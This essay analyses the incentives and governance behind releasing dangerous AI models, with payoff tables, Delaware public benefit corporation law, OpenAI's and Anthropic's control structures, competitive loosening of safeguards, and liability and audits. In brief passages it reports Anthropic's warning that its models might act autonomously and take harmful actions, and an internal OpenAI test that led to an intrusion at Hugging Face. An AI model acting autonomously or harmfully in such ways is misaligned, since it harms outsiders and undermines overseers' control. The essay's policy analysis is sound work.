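Suppose a company can sell a model that finds software flaws. The company would earn a profit of 10, and its users would gain 15 more than they pay. Criminals would also use the model, causing 40 of harm to people who are neither customers nor investors. The company expects to bear a tenth of that harm.

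- Company: 10 − (0.1 × 40) = 6
- Society: 10 + 15 − 40 = −15

The company ends up 6 ahead and its users 15 ahead, while outsiders bear the remaining 36. Nobody who took part in the sale has a reason to object to it.

The share of harm that the company bears determines how dangerous a release it will accept.

| Share of harm the company bears | Company's payoff when the harm is 40 | Harm above which it would not release |
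|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 6 | 100 |
| 25 per cent | 0 | 40 |
| 40 per cent | −6 | 25 |
| 100 per cent | −30 | 10 |

Society gains from the release as long as the harm stays below 25, which is the profit plus the users' gain. In this example, the company would release under the same condition if it bore 40 per cent of the harm. If it bore all the harm, it would refuse a release that caused 20 of harm because it does not receive the users' gain of 15, even though society would gain 5 overall. The right share varies between releases because it depends on how much of the benefit the company can charge for.

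### When restriction pays

A company interest test can also lead a company to restrict a model too much. Suppose a company can sell a model at a high price to a few approved customers, or cheaply to everyone. Wide release would let thousands of small organisations repair their software, which would also protect the people who rely on them.

| | Approved customers only | Wide release |
|---|---|---|
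| Company's profit | 12 | 8 |
| Gain to users and the people they protect | 5 | 30 |
| Harm to outsiders from misuse | 0 | 15 |
| Company's payoff, bearing a tenth of the harm | 12 | 6.5 |
| Society's result | 17 | 23 |

The company restricts the model, and society forgoes a further 6. Making the company bear more of the harm would not help. If it bore 40 per cent, its payoff from wide release would fall to 2, giving it even more reason to restrict.

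Commey traces this mistake to what a laboratory gains from control. Restricted access protects its subscription revenue, its users' dependence, the data it collects and its influence over products that others build on the model. The laboratory keeps all of these even if the restriction gives defenders no extra time. Open release can be just as self-interested, because it can spread a developer's technical standard or undercut a competitor's paid product while outsiders bear the harm from misuse. Commey therefore wants reviewers to estimate separately the security benefit, the benefit of access, the laboratory's own gain and the harm to outsiders.

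Such a loss may barely show up in a company's accounts. When commercial models refused Hugging Face's requests after the July attack, the providers lost payment for a few requests at most.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

Anthropic and the OpenAI company that sells its models are Delaware public benefit corporations, a form of for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, the form dates to 2013, and nearly two dozen such companies have listed their shares or plan to do so soon.

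Section 365(a) of the state's General Corporation Law requires the directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Justia's *Duties of directors* (2024) and Counsel Stack's *Duties of directors* (2026) give the same text.

In principle, this corrects the first example. Directors who follow section 365(a) have to consider all 40 of the harm, including the 36 that will never reach the company's accounts. But the law sets no weights, and section 365(b) removes most of the duty's force. PocketLaw's *Duties of directors* explains that a director does not owe a duty to a person just because the company's conduct affects that person's interests. If thieves use a model to steal a hospital's records, the directors had to balance the hospital's interests,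 but the hospital cannot sue them for doing it badly.

Courts also review the balancing lightly. Directors satisfy their duties to the stockholders and the corporation if their decision is informed and disinterested and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that read the test results and had no personal conflict would usually win a lawsuit over releasing the model, because sensible people disagree about such releases.

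According to Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, Section 367 lets stockholders sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, or at least $2 million worth in a listed company. Anthropic's expected value when it filed to list its shares was $1.5 trillion, and 2 per cent of that is $30 billion. Listing therefore allows many more investors to sue, but it doesn't extend that right to anyone else.

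Investors have little reason to sue on behalf of strangers. They would have to pay the lawyers, and winning would reduce the company's profit and probably the value of their shares. An investor could also sue a board for being too cautious, because stockholders' financial interests are one of the three interests that directors must balance. An advocacy group could buy $2 million of stock in advance to represent outsiders, but its suit would face the same lenient review.

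Outsiders also have little information. Akin Gump notes that a Delaware public benefit corporation needs to report on its social goals only to its stockholders, and only once every two years.

The law does give directors of a public benefit corporation more freedom to turn down money. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its directors must normally seek the best price they can reasonably get, a rule known as Revlon after a 1986 case. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes a ruling of 29 July 2026 in which Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that courts cannot apply this rule to a public benefit corporation because it conflicts with the balancing duty. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains that the directors do not have to pursue the highest value to the exclusion of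 the company's purpose and the people it affects.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the site. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused.

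The July ruling concerned the sale of a company, so it gives only indirect guidance on releasing a product, and Weil notes that cases on these directors' duties remain scarce. The ruling protects a board that chooses to give up money for the public's sake but does not require any board to do so. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

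### OpenAI: taking investors out of safety decisions

OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it agreed to create a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would control.

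The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that Attorney General Kathy Jennings secured before agreeing, on 28 October 2025, not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, contains matching terms.

Both documents exclude investors' interests from safety decisions. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or "any other interest". California required OpenAI to put this rule in its certificate of incorporation, which makes it harder to change than an internal policy.

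If directors followed the rule, it would correct the decisions in both earlier examples. In the first, they would ignore the company's profit, compare a gain of 15 with a harm of 40, and refuse. In the second, restriction brings a gain of 5, while wide release brings a gain of 30 and a harm of 15, so they would release the model widely. Making a company pay for more of the harm would correct only the first decision.

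The rule applies to "safety and security issues", but the California agreement does not specify who decides what counts as one. If a model is too expensive for small defenders, OpenAI could treat that as a pricing issue and consider profit again. The ban on considering "any other interest" also excludes the interests of victims and defenders, unless the directors treat them as part of the mission. A mission to benefit all of humanity is broad enough to include them, but it gives no guidance when some people gain and others lose.

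The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee is the main check. It can require safety measures or stop a release even if the model is below OpenAI's risk thresholds. The chief executive ordinarily makes the final decision under the Preparedness Framework, so the committee could stop a release that the chief executive wanted. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, including internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and see its papers.

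Section 367 gives outsiders no representative, but under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". California gets at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint the company's directors. Officials can hire experts to examine the change at the nonprofit's expense, and OpenAI must make senior staff available to meet officials every quarter. Under the agreement, disputes go to a San Francisco court and only the attorney general or OpenAI can bring them, so a business that an OpenAI model has harmed would have to persuade an official to act.

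The nonprofit's independence is the weakest part. The agreements require only two of its directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board. The others may serve on both boards, with yearly training on the duties they owe to each. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. His objection concerns OpenAI's record before the new terms took effect, and the committee's power to halt a release addresses it only if the committee is willing to use that power.

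OpenAI might also try to loosen the terms. One expert told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The nonprofit can also give up the shares that let it control the company. California would have to receive notice of the resulting changes, but the agreement does not explicitly give the state a right to veto them.

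### Anthropic: limiting investors' votes

OpenAI's agreement restricts what its directors may consider. Anthropic kept Delaware law's definition of its directors' duty to balance interests but restricted who can vote them out.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its October filing to sell shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock. The two most important, held by a trust and by the founders, have one share each.

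| Holder | Voting power | Financial rights of that class |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| The seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors | None |
| Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | The other 49.9 per cent | Full |
| Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Full |
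| Other employees | Certain limited matters | None |

Public investors therefore have almost no means of pushing Anthropic to release a model. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, it is voted in the same proportions as the ordinary stockholders' votes, which would return some influence to the public.

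The founders have money at stake as well. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company. Each holding is therefore about 1.4 per cent, or roughly $21 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent, which would leave about $4 billion each. The pledge weakens the link between a release decision and a founder's personal wealth, but does not remove it. A higher share price would also increase the donations, so even a founder who cares only about charity has a reason to want one.

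The trust's five seats are for people with no financial interest in Anthropic. In October 2026 its members were the global health executive Neil Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four members is mainly known for work on AI safety, which supports this view. But the trustees' job is to choose directors, and a board can hire specialists.

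The trustees cannot directly stop a release or, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, dismiss the chief executive. They would have to replace enough directors to change the board's mind, which would be slow if a model were due out the following week. The board has its own safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its two members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official.

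Others can override the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's designers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, said that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and called this a failsafe that protects stockholders. On thezvi's reading of the 2026 filing, the founders and employees can overrule the trust by acting together. That power would let them remove trustees who had become reckless or incompetent, but also trustees who had held back a profitable model.

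The founders' control will end eventually, but the trust's power has no end date. If the group that holds the founders' share includes fewer than three founders for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slow a hostile takeover but also make it harder for stockholders to remove a careless board.

### What Anthropic told investors

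Anthropic warned investors that pursuing its public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholder value. The warning makes it harder for an investor to complain later that the company concealed this possibility, but it does not commit Anthropic to giving up any particular sale. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* had earlier described the company's legal form similarly, as giving the board "latitude" to weigh effects on outsiders when deciding whether to deploy a system.

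Anthropic used that latitude when it kept Mythos Preview off general sale. But the restriction also had commercial benefits, so it does not show how Anthropic would act if caution brought only losses. Experts told Boston 25 News that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. thezvi thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

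The filing is more specific about harm. Anthropic wrote that its models might behave in unintended or autonomous ways and take harmful actions. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the company also told investors the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure. These warnings appear among 94 pages of risks to the company, which the law on share sales requires it to disclose. Investors can use them to judge how a catastrophe might affect the share price, but the people it would injure can't use them to judge their own risk.

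### Staff who feared that profit would win

In November 2026, Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI considered the companies' unreleased models too dangerous to release. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises the report and says that employees also feared their leaders would put profit ahead of safety. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models.

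OpenAI replied that its releases could take longer under safety rules it had recently introduced. Anthropic told Axios that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. Business Today reported that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen its security.

The employees were anonymous and were predicting what their leaders would do, so their fears don't prove that either company had chosen profit over safety, but they know more than outsiders about how the companies make such choices. Anthropic's delay is the most useful of the replies because the company took an action to its own disadvantage, though a company also has a commercial reason to prevent the theft of a valuable model. Neither company said how much revenue it had given up or named a release it had cancelled.

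The pressure had also just become more visible, because in early trading on the day of the report, Anthropic's publicly traded shares fell below their initial price for the first time. The founders can outvote disappointed investors, but a falling share price still makes it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in stock.

### Clauses that loosen when a rival releases

Competition can weaken a safety rule even if investors have no vote. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High-capability model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

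Anthropic takes a different approach in its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising only part of what it recommends for the whole industry. The share filing is consistent with this. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but wants the whole industry to adopt the other measures for controlling the pace of development. Anthropic also told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve its own AI.

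The marginal risk argument for such clauses is that once criminals can use a rival's unprotected model, strict filters on a second model mostly drive honest customers to the less careful company.

An example shows when such a clause helps. Companies A and B sell similar models. Either can win customers by relaxing its safeguards, which also harms outsiders. Each bears a tenth of the harm it causes, and the payoffs below already include that share.

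| | B keeps its safeguards | B relaxes them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its safeguards** | A 10, B 10; harm to outsiders 0 | A 6, B 12; harm 20 |
| **A relaxes them** | A 12, B 6; harm 20 | A 8.5, B 8.5; harm 30 |

If each company looks only at its own payoff, it does better by relaxing, whatever the other does. Both then relax, each gets 8.5 instead of 10, and outsiders bear almost all of the 30 in harm.

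Now suppose each company has promised to relax its safeguards only after the other does, and each can see what the other is doing. A company that relaxes first gets 12 briefly and 8.5 afterwards. If its rival responds quickly, relaxing first leaves it worse off overall, so both keep their safeguards. A conditional promise can therefore be more stable than an unconditional one, which leaves the careful company with 6 and under pressure to break its promise.

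This result may not hold. A third company with no such promise can move first, and the clauses then allow the other two to follow. The companies may also disagree about whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and the company making that judgement gains customers if it finds that they are not. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can relax its safeguards in one step, but it can relax them further if the rival does. Kreps similarly asked whether competition from open Chinese models would lead American companies to reconsider their safeguards.

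OpenAI's governance rules don't let its directors cite lost sales when deciding safety issues, and loosening safeguards is surely one. They would have to argue that the change serves the mission, for example because customers would otherwise move to a more dangerous product. Anthropic's rules let its directors give some weight to lost sales in their own right.

### What would make companies count the harm

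**Liability.** People whom a model has harmed have no claim under section 365, but they can still sue the developer under ordinary law, for instance for negligence. To win, they must usually trace the harm to the model, show that the developer was careless and prove that the carelessness caused their loss. Suppose victims can trace half of the harm, courts hold the developer responsible for 40 per cent of what they trace, and awards cover half of each loss:

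0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

The company then bears a tenth of the harm, as in the first example. Lawmakers could raise any of the three factors. If developers had to pay for traceable harm without proof of carelessness, the share would rise to 25 per cent, and the company would break even on a release that did 40 of harm. If they also had to keep records that made every case traceable, the share would reach 50 per cent. The company would then refuse any release that did more than 20 of harm, a stricter limit than society's 25.

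Tracing is often the hardest step. The Hugging Face intrusion was unusual because the attacker's developer and the victim both had detailed logs. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scam email cannot tell which model wrote it, and if the scammer ran an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody else has a record either.

Liability also becomes weaker as the harm grows, because once damages exceed what a company has, it pays nothing more for a larger disaster. By Greenblatt's figures for COVID-19's death toll and the value of a life, a pandemic of that size would do at least $30 trillion of damage. A company worth $1.5 trillion could pay for at most 5 per cent of that, even if every victim won in court.

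An insurer charges for risk before any harm occurs, and can offer a lower premium for better security or stricter filters. But it covers only what the company might have to pay. In the first example, the fair premium would be about 4, because the other 36 would never become a claim. Insurance therefore makes a company notice its liability earlier but doesn't increase that liability.

Anthropic's warning to investors suggests that insurers may not cover the worst cases. A government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of insurance before releasing a dangerous model. If no insurer would accept the risk, this rule would amount to a ban on release, even for a model that defenders badly needed.

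Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the voluntary White House accord of September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

Auditors can make it harder for a company to understate harm or ignore its own rules, but they do not change who bears the harm. How much they help depends on who chooses and pays them, whether they can publish their findings, and above all the standard they apply. An auditor who checked only whether a company had applied its own interest test correctly would approve the first release, because 10 minus 4 is 6. A more useful standard would require the company to estimate the full harm of 40 and show its evidence. It would also require a count of the legitimate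 defenders the company had refused, since they appear in neither its profits nor its legal costs.
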